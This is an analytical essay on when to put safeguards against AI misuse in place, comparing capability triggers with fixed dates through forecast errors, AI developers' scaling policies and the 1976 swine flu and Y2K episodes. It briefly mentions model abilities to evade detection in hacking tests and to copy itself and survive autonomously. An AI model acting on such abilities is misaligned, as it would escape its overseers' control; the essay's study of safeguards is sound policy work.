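Planners can assume that a hacking threshold may arrive in little more than half the forecast time. Cybench scores rose by 47 points when forecasters expected 27, and AISI's newer estimate of the doubling rate is also about 1.7 times its older one. If a forecast puts a dangerous level of hacking 16 months away, planners should ask whether their safeguard could be ready in nine. This is a rule of thumb from two cases, and it shouldn't be applied to a forecast that is already aggressive, such as *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%. At 75%, something the scenario put 12 months away would take 16.

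In written biology, expert forecasts were off by years, and AI already has the ability the experts were asked about, so planners should use current test results instead. In laboratory biology, forecasts of success with AI were about five times too high in the only trial so far. Planners shouldn't divide future forecasts by five on that basis, because the next trial would use much better models. They can assume only that the benefit to novices was small in mid-2025, and the benefit now is unknown.

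No one has measured the error in forecasts of AI persuasion, so planners can't use it to adjust new forecasts. They can expect influence operations to adopt AI tools quickly, as many already have, but they shouldn't assume that the tools' effect on voters will grow as fast as their use.

### Did verifiability predict the direction of the errors?

Forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, the virology test and Zero Energy, where a computer can check the answer. They overestimated progress in the laboratory trial, where checking takes weeks and materials. Irregular's test results also fit the expectation that AI would improve more slowly at evading detection. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in every kind of short exercise except evading detection, where their scores were nearly the same (52% and 51%).

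But Wei's law, which concerns how easily AI learns a task, fits these forecasting errors less well than it seems to. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, an automatically graded coding benchmark, predicting 88% when the result was about 81%. Many of the *AI 2027* predictions that proved too fast also concerned abilities that are easy to measure. The law doesn't explain the error in the election warnings, which were wrong about voters rather than about what AI could make. It also predicts which abilities will grow fastest, not which forecasts will be wrong, and forecasters who took it into account would already have expected faster progress in hacking.

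A repeat of the novice trial would be a better test, because forecasts for it already exist. After seeing the first results, forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If models improve first at choosing the right pieces of DNA, as the verifiability argument implies, more novices should reach the hands-on stage, and the success rate will depend on how many fail there.

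## Should safeguards start on a fixed date or at a capability trigger?

A capability trigger suits safeguards that take only weeks to put in place, while those that take years are better started on a fixed date. For the many safeguards in between, combining the two usually works better than using either alone. The choice also depends on how accurately tests can measure the danger, because a poor test can set off the trigger too early or too late.

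### Who uses each design

A capability trigger requires a safeguard to start once a measured capability reaches a certain level. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, calls such rules if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place and must delay the model until they are ready.

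In his main example, the trigger is a model that could advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. With the model's help, a novice with a college education, about $50,000 and six months would have a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it securely enough that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it.

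People who disagree about when, or whether, a dangerous capability will arrive can still agree on a capability trigger. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguards then too, and someone who doubts it will ever arrive expects to pay for little more than testing.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied safeguards to capability triggers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

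OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model is High for hacking if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

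Laws mostly use fixed dates. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most capable models, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act phases in its duties over several years, and the American policy on DNA orders also has fixed phases.

Fixed dates and capability triggers can be used together. Anthropic's post *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) points out that New York, California and the EU have started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These laws set the date by which a company must have a framework, but the company largely chooses the triggers in it.

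### How early must a trigger sit?

A trigger at the dangerous level itself is too late for any safeguard that takes time to build. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at level *T* and doubles every *D* months, and the safeguard has a lead time of *L* months. Counting back *L* months from the moment the capability reaches *T* removes *L*/*D* doublings, so work has to start when the capability stands at

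$$\frac{T}{2^{L/D}}$$

The table uses a dangerous level of 16 hours and AISI's two estimates of how fast hacking ability doubles.

| Lead time of the safeguard | Trigger if ability doubles every 4.7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 14.5 hours | 15.1 hours |
| 12 months | 2.7 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 24 months | 28 minutes | 2 hours |
| 36 months | 5 minutes | 42 minutes |

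The growth rate hardly affects the trigger for a safeguard that takes three weeks to put in place. For one that takes 36 months, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the trigger is about nine times as high at the slower growth rate as at the faster one. A 36-month safeguard started when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 16 minutes on AISI's test would have been about eight months late at the faster rate and 11 months early at the slower one.

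A trigger limits the damage from a bad forecast, though planners still need a forecast if the lead time is long. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build and must be ready when the horizon reaches 16 hours. The horizon is one hour today, and planners expect it to double every eight months, but it actually doubles every 4.7. It therefore reaches 16 hours in about 19 months instead of the expected 32. If planners schedule the safeguard to be ready in month 32, it arrives 13 months late. If they instead start building when the horizon reaches 5.7 hours, a trigger based on the same wrong forecast, they start in month 12 and the safeguard arrives about five months late.

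A capability trigger loses most of its advantage if nobody notices for six months that the model has passed it. Planners can allow for this by adding the time between tests to the lead time. In October 2024, Anthropic extended its maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to rush. At the faster growth rate, that change would lower the trigger for a 12-month safeguard from 1.8 hours to 1.1 hours, and yearly tests would lower it to 28 minutes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that annual assessments will be too slow if highly capable AI arrives in the late 2020s.

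The adaptation buffer, by contrast, raises the trigger, but only for safeguards outside the model. If defenders have another 5.5 months before the ability reaches open-weight models, the trigger for the 12-month safeguard rises from 2.7 hours to about 6.1 hours.

Anthropic's first policy called for a margin of this sort, a sixfold buffer, measured in training resources, between its warning tests and the dangerous level of capability. It dropped the figure in 2024. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one field were never designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence.

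### How triggers fail

A test's tasks may be too short to show whether a model has reached the trigger. The longest task in AISI's hacking test is 12 hours, so the test can't show whether a model has reached 16 hours. A trigger of 2.7 hours is well within the test's range, which is another reason to set triggers low.

Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

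Developers also judge their own results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many thresholds depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful", so each company has to decide how much help to an attacker is too much. A company may also have a lot to lose if it decides that its model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because crossing the higher thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he works there, and outsiders have limited means of checking.

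As one remedy, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every leading developer have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of its tests and risk reports. Anthropic's own *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is weaker. It leaves the final decision on each risk report to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, and it automatically requires an outside review only if a model could largely automate AI research and the published report leaves out important information.

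A company can also rewrite a threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In 2024, the company turned this into a checkpoint that only prompts more testing, because it had decided the ability didn't justify those safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. Three of the policy's four revisions between April and July 2026 changed a threshold.

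Some of these changes were probably improvements. Anthropic explained the change in May 2025 by arguing that its main biological danger was many people tricking a model, not an employee stealing it. But a company that writes, interprets and revises its own trigger can nearly always find a reason not to set it off.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that people act on the triggers they would have written several years ago. This would stop standards from drifting, but it would also preserve old mistakes. It might be better to let a company loosen a threshold only after an outside body has published its opinion of the change.

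### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which had given its capability triggers their force. The new policy still lists capability thresholds, but it separates what the whole industry should do at each one from what Anthropic plans to do alone. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections.

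The policy commits Anthropic to delay a model that could largely automate AI research if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has good safeguards that Anthropic doesn't yet match. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider a pause in other cases.

Anthropic gives three main reasons for the change. The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had not moved towards requiring the same safeguards of everyone, and some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Karnofsky adds that a goal motivates people only if it is ambitious and achievable. The goal of making models resist tricks to get weapons advice led many teams to work together, but the goals for the next level seemed too remote to create the same urgency.

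Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. His objection is fair, even though Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, because outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome. But Karnofsky's account suggests that keeping the old commitment would also have had a drawback, because the threat of a pause gave the company a reason to play down what its models could do. If an independent body had judged the test results, Anthropic could have kept that threat with less risk of distorting the evidence.

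### Two triggers that went off early

In May 2025, Anthropic made its best-known use of a trigger by activating the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They included stronger protection against theft of the model, special access for trusted users, and classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it hadn't shown that its model could help a novice make such a weapon.

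More than nine months later, even after the laboratory trial of novices, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Waiting for the trial would have left the model without those safeguards for about nine months and then produced an ambiguous result, even if one could call the decision a false alarm. Anthropic describes the cost of the safeguards as reasonable, although Karnofsky is unsure whether they were worth all the effort.

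Anthropic could act on weak evidence because it had already done much of the work on the safeguards. In October 2024, it published a plan for them and said its teams were building them. Finishing the safeguards took at least seven more months. If the company had started only in May 2025, it would have had to delay the model or release it without them.

OpenAI followed a similar path in hacking in 2026, but much faster. In February, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. On August 7, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two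 days later, it began releasing Astra but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's doubt lasted 25 days, whereas Anthropic's was still unresolved after more than nine months. This fits the verifiability argument, since success at hacking is much quicker to check. Astra's later results on Zero Energy also support OpenAI's decision, though that network had no active defenders.

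The Astra case also shows that a trigger may require little once a model crosses it. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that Karnofsky described in 2024, which OpenAI has since revised, the company could continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was High or lower. Astra might have passed that older rule if its safeguards reduced the risk enough, but OpenAI would again have been the judge. It is therefore more useful to ask which safeguards a trigger starts than whether the company announces that a model has crossed it.

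### How calendars fail

Dates are easier to enforce than triggers. A regulator doesn't need to test a model to know that January 1 has passed, and companies know when to have staff and equipment ready. But a date doesn't move when AI improves faster than expected. The RAISE Act, for example, takes effect four months after OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

Legislators can also postpone a date. The EU's AI Act originally set August 2, 2026, for most of its duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, and August 2, 2027, for AI built into certain regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July 2026 moved these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. If hacking ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow more than tenfold in 16 months.

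The postponed duties mostly concern dangers other than hacking, so the delay didn't itself leave a gap of that size in protection against hackers. The AI Act's duties for developers of the most capable general models began in August 2025. But a rule on misuse could also be delayed, and the White House's policy on DNA orders was already 15 months late.

Postponing a fixed start date is sometimes reasonable, because companies can't comply with a technical rule if nobody has written the standards. Forcing them to try would produce paperwork rather than safety. A fixed date at least makes the delay visible. With a capability trigger, a company can quietly decide that a model falls just short of the threshold, and outsiders may never learn how close it was.

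### Two ways to combine them

Developers can combine the two approaches by building a safeguard by a fixed date and activating it at a trigger. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards came close to this, although the company didn't set a public date for finishing them. Once a safeguard exists, the trigger only has to allow for the time needed to switch it on. If that takes one month, the trigger in the earlier example rises from 2.7 hours to almost 14 at the faster growth rate. The higher trigger spares honest users the restrictions for longer and gives developers more time to find out whether the danger is real.

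Anthropic's new policy moves in this direction by adding a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, some with dates. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic timed its goals to the possibility of AI automating research as soon as early 2027. One goal was to make its own testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than the participants in its public reward program. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a target date of January 1, 2027, and a completion date of October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic graded itself and may revise the goals, so such a goal is still weaker than a legal deadline.

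The other combination is a date that a trigger can bring forward. For example, a law could require DNA suppliers to screen private buyers from January 2029, or six months after a government laboratory finds that AI substantially helps novices, whichever comes first. Screening would then start even if nobody runs another laboratory trial, and it could start earlier if AI progresses faster than legislators expected.

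Six months' notice would be useless if NIST had not yet approved any screening software. Governments therefore have to do the slow work, such as writing standards and hiring inspectors, on a fixed schedule, and let the trigger set the date of only the last step. They should also decide what can delay a date. The European Commission proposed starting the postponed AI Act duties when technical standards were available, with a final deadline. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which are simpler for companies but don't let the duties start sooner if the standards are ready early.

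### Which design suits which field?

For hacking, triggers work well for safeguards that take up to about a year, because researchers can test a new model quickly and have a growth rate to plan with. Developers should set the triggers low and act when they can't rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did. They also need a supply of harder tests. Slower measures, such as replacing old equipment in power stations, need fixed start dates now. By the formula, a trigger for a three-year project would have gone off when AI could complete only tasks that take an expert a few minutes.

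Whether a safeguard against biological misuse should start on a date or at a trigger depends on the stage of misuse it addresses. Classifiers and restricted access can start while the danger is still uncertain, because developers can prepare them in advance and loosen them later. DNA screening, vaccines and respirators take much longer to put in place, and nobody has measured a doubling time for laboratory skill that would show where to set a trigger. Governments should therefore schedule these measures, and speed them up if a repeat of the novice trial gives reason to.

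Capability triggers are least useful for influence operations and fraud. Karnofsky concludes in a Carnegie Endowment paper that if-then commitments fit badly where harm builds up through many small incidents, and that noticing and reacting to problems may work better. Platforms and banks already see individual fake accounts and stolen payments, so they could respond to a rise in those rather than to a model's score on a persuasion test. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend matching the timing of action to the evidence available in each field.

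Safeguards introduced in response to incidents still need a deadline. Voice-cloning fraud produced a clear warning in 2019, but nobody had to act on it by a set date. A regulator could review fraud reports every six months and be required to publish either new measures or its reasons for waiting. A fixed date can also work in a poorly measured field. For example, banks could comply with Britain's refund rules for bank transfers without knowing how good voice clones had become.

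## Is it worse to prepare too early or too late?

Preparing too late is usually worse when the harm would be enormous and irreversible, as with a pandemic. When the harm is smaller and repairable, preparing too early can be worse, especially if the safeguard burdens many honest people. Planners can avoid much of this dilemma by starting with measures that would be useful even if the danger never came.

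### A simple rule and its inputs

The simplest rule is to adopt a safeguard if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

$$p \times L \times s > C$$

A safeguard is worth adopting when *p* × *L* × *s* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of harm without the safeguard, *L* is the loss if the harm occurs, *s* is the share of that loss the safeguard prevents, and *C* is its full cost, including any honest work it blocks. For example, if there is a 10% chance of a $500 million loss and a safeguard would prevent half of it, the safeguard is worth adopting if its full cost is less than $25 million.

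Hacking and fraud incidents happen often enough that planners can roughly estimate their probability and losses from past records. Large epidemics caused by people leave no such record, so planners have to rely on expert judgment, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's median estimate of a 0.3% annual chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people. American regulators often value preventing a death at $10 million or more. At $10 million each, 100,000 deaths amount to $1 trillion, so a measure that lowered the annual risk by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $1 billion a year.

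The share of the loss that a safeguard prevents is probably the weakest input, because it depends on how attackers respond. The cost can also mislead if it comes from a budget, which leaves out the honest work a safeguard blocks or makes possible. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it. Without spam filters, fewer people would use email.

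### An invented example

Suppose a government has money for only one safeguard, against either AI-assisted hacking or an AI-assisted biological attack. Each safeguard would halve the loss from the threat it targets. Hacking has a 0.8 probability of causing serious harm, with a loss of 100, and a biological attack has a 0.05 probability, with a loss of 1,000. All these numbers are invented.

The expected benefit of the cyber safeguard is 0.8 × 100 × ½ = 40, and the expected benefit of the biological safeguard is 0.05 × 1,000 × ½ = 25, so the government should choose the cyber safeguard. But the biological safeguard becomes the better choice if the biological probability is above 0.08, which is only 1.6 times the original guess. Forecasts in this field have often been wrong by more than that. Doubling the estimated biological loss would also make the biological safeguard the better choice.

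Because the ranking is so sensitive, better information could be valuable. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that if a repeat of the novice laboratory trial found that AI made success five times as likely, the chance of a large human-caused outbreak would double. In the example, this finding would raise the biological probability from 0.05 to 0.10 and the benefit of the biological safeguard from 25 to 50. If there were a 20% chance of that result, the option to switch safeguards would be worth 0.2 × (50 − 40) = 2 units, or 5% of the original choice's benefit of 40.

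Another approach is to minimize the worst possible regret. Regret is how much more planners lose than they would have if they had known what was coming and planned for it.

| Choice | Expected benefit | Regret if only cyber harm occurs | Regret if only biological harm occurs | Regret if both occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguard | 40 | 0 | 500 | 450 |
| Biological safeguard | 25 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

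The worst regret is 500 for the cyber safeguard and 50 for the biological one, so minimizing the worst regret favors the biological safeguard. It would do so even if the chance of a biological attack were one in a million, because it ignores probabilities. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can justify almost any level of precautionary spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe, and this approach encourages that reasoning.

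A compromise is to calculate regret over the range of probabilities that planners find plausible. If they think the biological probability is between 0.01 and 0.10, they could lose up to 35 units of expected benefit (40 − 5) by choosing biology but at most 10 (50 − 40) by choosing cyber, so they should choose cyber. If they think the probability could be as high as 0.20, they could lose 60 by choosing cyber, and biology becomes the better choice. The choice changes when the top of the range reaches 0.15, so planners can focus on whether a probability that high is realistic.

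### How early is early enough?

The rule shows whether a safeguard is worthwhile but not when it should be ready. Suppose each month of having it too early costs *a*, and each month of needing it but not having it costs *b* on average. Getting it ready a month sooner saves *b* if the danger has already arrived and wastes *a* if it hasn't. Planners should therefore aim for the date by which the chance that the danger has arrived reaches

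$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If having safeguards ready a month late is as bad as having them ready a month early, planners should aim for the median forecast, the date by which the capability has a 50% chance of having arrived. If a month late is three times as bad, they should aim for the date by which that chance is 25%. For benchtop machines that make DNA 5,000 base pairs long, that date is August 2027, more than a year before the median forecast.

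The formula is less useful when a single month of exposure could be disastrous, because the average monthly harm is then a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. Planners who are unsure of either number will be equally unsure of the date the formula gives.

### What does preparing too early cost?

A safeguard that starts before the danger exists blocks honest work and prevents no harm. For example, if a model that can't yet help an attacker receives a million honest biology questions each month, a filter that wrongly stops 1% of them blocks about 10,000 each month.

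Security work suffers in the same way because defenders and criminals ask similar questions. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a request for the most effective ways to hack a particular network, which could come from a criminal or from a professional testing its defenses. They also worry that restricting academics' access would make it harder to study the models' limits and effects. Restricting a model too early could therefore delay the research that would show whether the restriction was necessary.

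Early safeguards also tend to be crude, and can block harmless requests while missing harmful ones. In 2023, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell pointed out that users could still get violent pictures by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. Waiting for a better filter can reduce both errors, but it leaves people unprotected in the meantime.

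Small companies may suffer most from early rules. If complying costs $1 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a startup earning $10 million but 0.01% for a company earning $10 billion. Sarma and colleagues argue that such costs favor large companies, and that barriers to open-source development could concentrate power in a few AI laboratories. Their argument is plausible, but they don't measure these effects, and they acknowledge that nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued.

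Preparing early can also use up money and public trust. Two disputed episodes, the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 and the repair of computers before the year 2000, give some evidence of how serious these losses are.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In February 1976, laboratories found a new flu virus, similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests showed it had spread to more than 200 people there. In March, the CDC, the federal disease control agency, proposed vaccinating the whole country, arguing in a memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed.

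The 1976 swine flu program vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped the program in December after finding what looked like an excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* reports more than 450 cases, or about one per 100,000 people vaccinated. Some of those people would probably have developed the disorder anyway.

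*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review the government requested from two Harvard scholars, describes a program marked by delays, legal complications and a progressive loss of credibility for health authorities. Its main criticism, in the chapter *Reflections*, is that the CDC combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, because they grew it in fertilized eggs and would normally soon have slaughtered the roosters that fertilized them. The decision to inject it was less urgent, so the government could have made the vaccine and waited for a clear sign of danger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size, before using it.

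Sencer and Millar (2006), two of the program's leaders, defend the decision to start vaccinating in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They recall that officials feared the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people, but leading skeptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months of another outbreak. Sencer and Millar accept that the decision deserves serious debate, but they still think it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. Sencer was also defending his own record, since he had directed the CDC and lost his job after the program.

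The program wasn't necessarily a mistake just because no pandemic came. Suppose there was a 1% chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 Americans, and vaccination would have saved half of them. The $137 million budget would then have saved an expected 500 lives, at about $274,000 each. That is cheap even after adjusting for inflation, so making the vaccine was easy to defend. Vaccinating millions of healthy people without any further sign of the virus was much harder to defend, because waiting would have preserved much of the benefit and avoided the side effects.

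Officials also refused to estimate how likely a pandemic was, telling Ford only that it was possible. When no new cases appeared over the summer, he therefore had no basis for changing course. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking in advance what evidence would change the plan. The World Health Organization chose to wait and see in 1976, but *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010) attributes this to member states' limited ability to produce vaccine, so the organization may not have judged the risk any better than US officials did.

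### The year-2000 computer repairs

Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion to find and fix the problem, though Thomas (2017) cautions in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that the evidence for this estimate is poor. Most of the failures on January 1, 2000, were minor.

In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems, yet it had no serious trouble. Many small businesses that had not prepared also did fine. Quiggin would have protected critical systems and fixed the rest when they failed. He also thinks evidence for this strategy was available beforehand. Consultants had predicted that 35% of failures would happen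 during 1999, but there were no reports of critical systems failing that year.

Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the Y2K problem, thinks the repairs prevented much worse trouble. When a Swedish nuclear plant tested its computers with the new date, the reactor shut down. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired without repairs. Some of the remaining failures were serious. A faulty program miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women in Britain, who received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

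Italy is also weaker evidence for waiting than it seems. Thomas cites an estimate that it spent $2.5 billion in 1999, about half as much per telephone line as the United States. Countries that started late also benefited from others' work, because suppliers had already corrected their products and automated tools had made repairs much cheaper. In 1996, fixing a line of code was expected to cost $1 to $2, but the cost eventually fell to a few cents. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't also wait for others to do the work. That might have been sensible for Australia, but some countries had to do the work first.

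The amount wasted therefore remains uncertain. The research company IDC estimated it at about $70 billion worldwide, according to Computerworld, which would be 14% to 23% of Thomas's range. Communications of the ACM calls the effort a success that also replaced some obsolete systems, but notes that some of the new hardware was unnecessary.

Both episodes damaged trust in later warnings. In the interview *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), Fineberg says that the credibility of public health suffered, and Thomas reports that people now cite the year-2000 scare as a reason to ignore experts on climate change. A false alarm about AI could have a similar effect.

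The year-2000 repairs suggest that, for AI, large organizations should prepare first and share their tools, so that small ones can start later and pay less. But waiting for failures is riskier when someone is trying to cause them, because a hacker can look for the hospital or power station where a failure would do the most damage, whereas a date error affects systems more or less at random.

### What does preparing too late cost?

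The most serious danger of delay is irreversible harm, such as deaths or the publication of a dangerous model that anyone can copy. Waiting to learn more is reasonable only if people will still be able to act on the information.

Late preparation also leads to rushed work, which can cause damage. Thomas describes an Australian utility company that hurriedly replaced its computer system before 2000 and then couldn't bill customers accurately. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. A last-minute repair to another system delayed flights across the American East Coast. A government that suddenly needs a rule against AI misuse might write one that blocks the wrong people or that nobody can enforce.

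Once a danger appears, extra money may not speed up some of the steps needed to respond. In 1976, slaughtering the roosters would have halted vaccine production for several months. Children didn't respond to a single dose, so researchers had to run a second trial. Sencer and Millar also point out that rare side effects show up only after many people have been vaccinated. Planners can sometimes shorten these steps by preparing in advance.

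The people who decide when to prepare respond to their own risks from acting too early or too late, which can differ greatly from the public's. Quiggin argues that a manager who spent too much on the year-2000 problem could always claim that the spending had worked, while one who spent too little risked blame and lawsuits after any failure. AI companies may instead have an incentive to do too little, like the banks and cloning services that responded slowly to voice-cloning fraud.

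### Is growth rate the wrong guide?

A planner could reasonably object that growth rates matter much less than severity, reversibility and lead time. The invented example doesn't use growth rates. Governments restrict access to nuclear weapons because the weapons are so destructive and hard to defend against, and they would do so even if the technology never improved. Anderljung and Hazell likewise argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restrictions make most sense under three conditions, none of which refers to growth: the harm is large, other safeguards are insufficient and the restrictions can be targeted.

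The objection is right that fast growth alone doesn't make a field a priority. Rapid progress in AI's ability to write spam may deserve less attention than slow progress in its ability to help people make viruses. Fast growth can also matter less when harm is already likely. In the example, the probability of cyber harm can rise only from 0.8 to 1, which would increase the benefit of the cyber safeguard from 40 to 50.

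But growth affects how long the other inputs stay valid. If the biological probability of 0.05 doubles every year, it will take about eight months to pass 0.08, the point at which the biological safeguard becomes the better choice. If it doubles every three years, it will take about two years. If the safeguard takes 14 months to build, work should start immediately in the fast case but could wait about ten months in the slow one. Growth can also increase the size of the loss. If better hacking tools let criminals do twice as much damage, the benefit of the cyber safeguard doubles from 40 to 80, and the biological probability has to pass 0.16 before the biological safeguard becomes the better choice.

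Growth rates therefore help planners decide when to revisit their priorities, provided they don't treat growth in ability as growth in harm. Where planners have no growth rate, as in laboratory biology, they have to give more weight to severity and lead time.

### Measures worth having under any forecast

One way to find safeguards that don't depend on a forecast is to ask whether they would still be worthwhile if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Suppose a disease detection system costs 10 units a year and would save 500 if an AI-assisted attack occurred. If that were its only use, the system would be worth its cost only if the annual probability of an attack were above 2%. If it also saved 8 units a year by catching natural outbreaks, its expected savings from attacks would only need to cover the remaining 2 units, so a probability above 0.4% would be enough.

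Several measures pass this test:

- *Patching capacity.* Paying more maintainers and testing updates faster would also help against hackers who don't use AI.
- *Disease detection.* The same sewage samples and laboratories can reveal natural outbreaks and deliberate ones. In 1976, health workers identified the new flu strain within weeks without computers, and their monitoring of vaccinated people found the excess of Guillain-Barré cases.
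- *Inventories.* Many companies learned what computers and software they owned only because of the year-2000 repairs. They need the same information to install urgent patches or disconnect old machines.
- *Testing and expertise.* Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build the ability to evaluate AI systems and follow trends. Skilled staff can move to a new danger if the expected one doesn't appear.

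Other preparations, such as making a vaccine without injecting it, are worthwhile because they make later action possible at little cost. But vaccines expire and technical standards go out of date, so governments also have to pay for upkeep.

These measures still need a budget limit, because the first extra team of maintainers may fix dangerous flaws while the twentieth may find only minor ones. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if powerful AI arrives within a few years, many long-term preparations won't be ready. They recommend starting immediately and giving priority to quick measures. For example, a hospital could list its internet-connected equipment this month, then decide which machines to replace over several years.

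Quiggin proposes two checks on waste that would also suit AI safeguards. Governments could appoint someone to argue against the prevailing view before they spend money, and evaluate the results afterward. Australia's effort to fix the year-2000 computer bug cost an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but the government's final report was 17 pages long and contained no cost-benefit analysis. An evaluation of AI safeguards would need records from the start, including how many honest requests a filter blocked and how long companies took to install patches.
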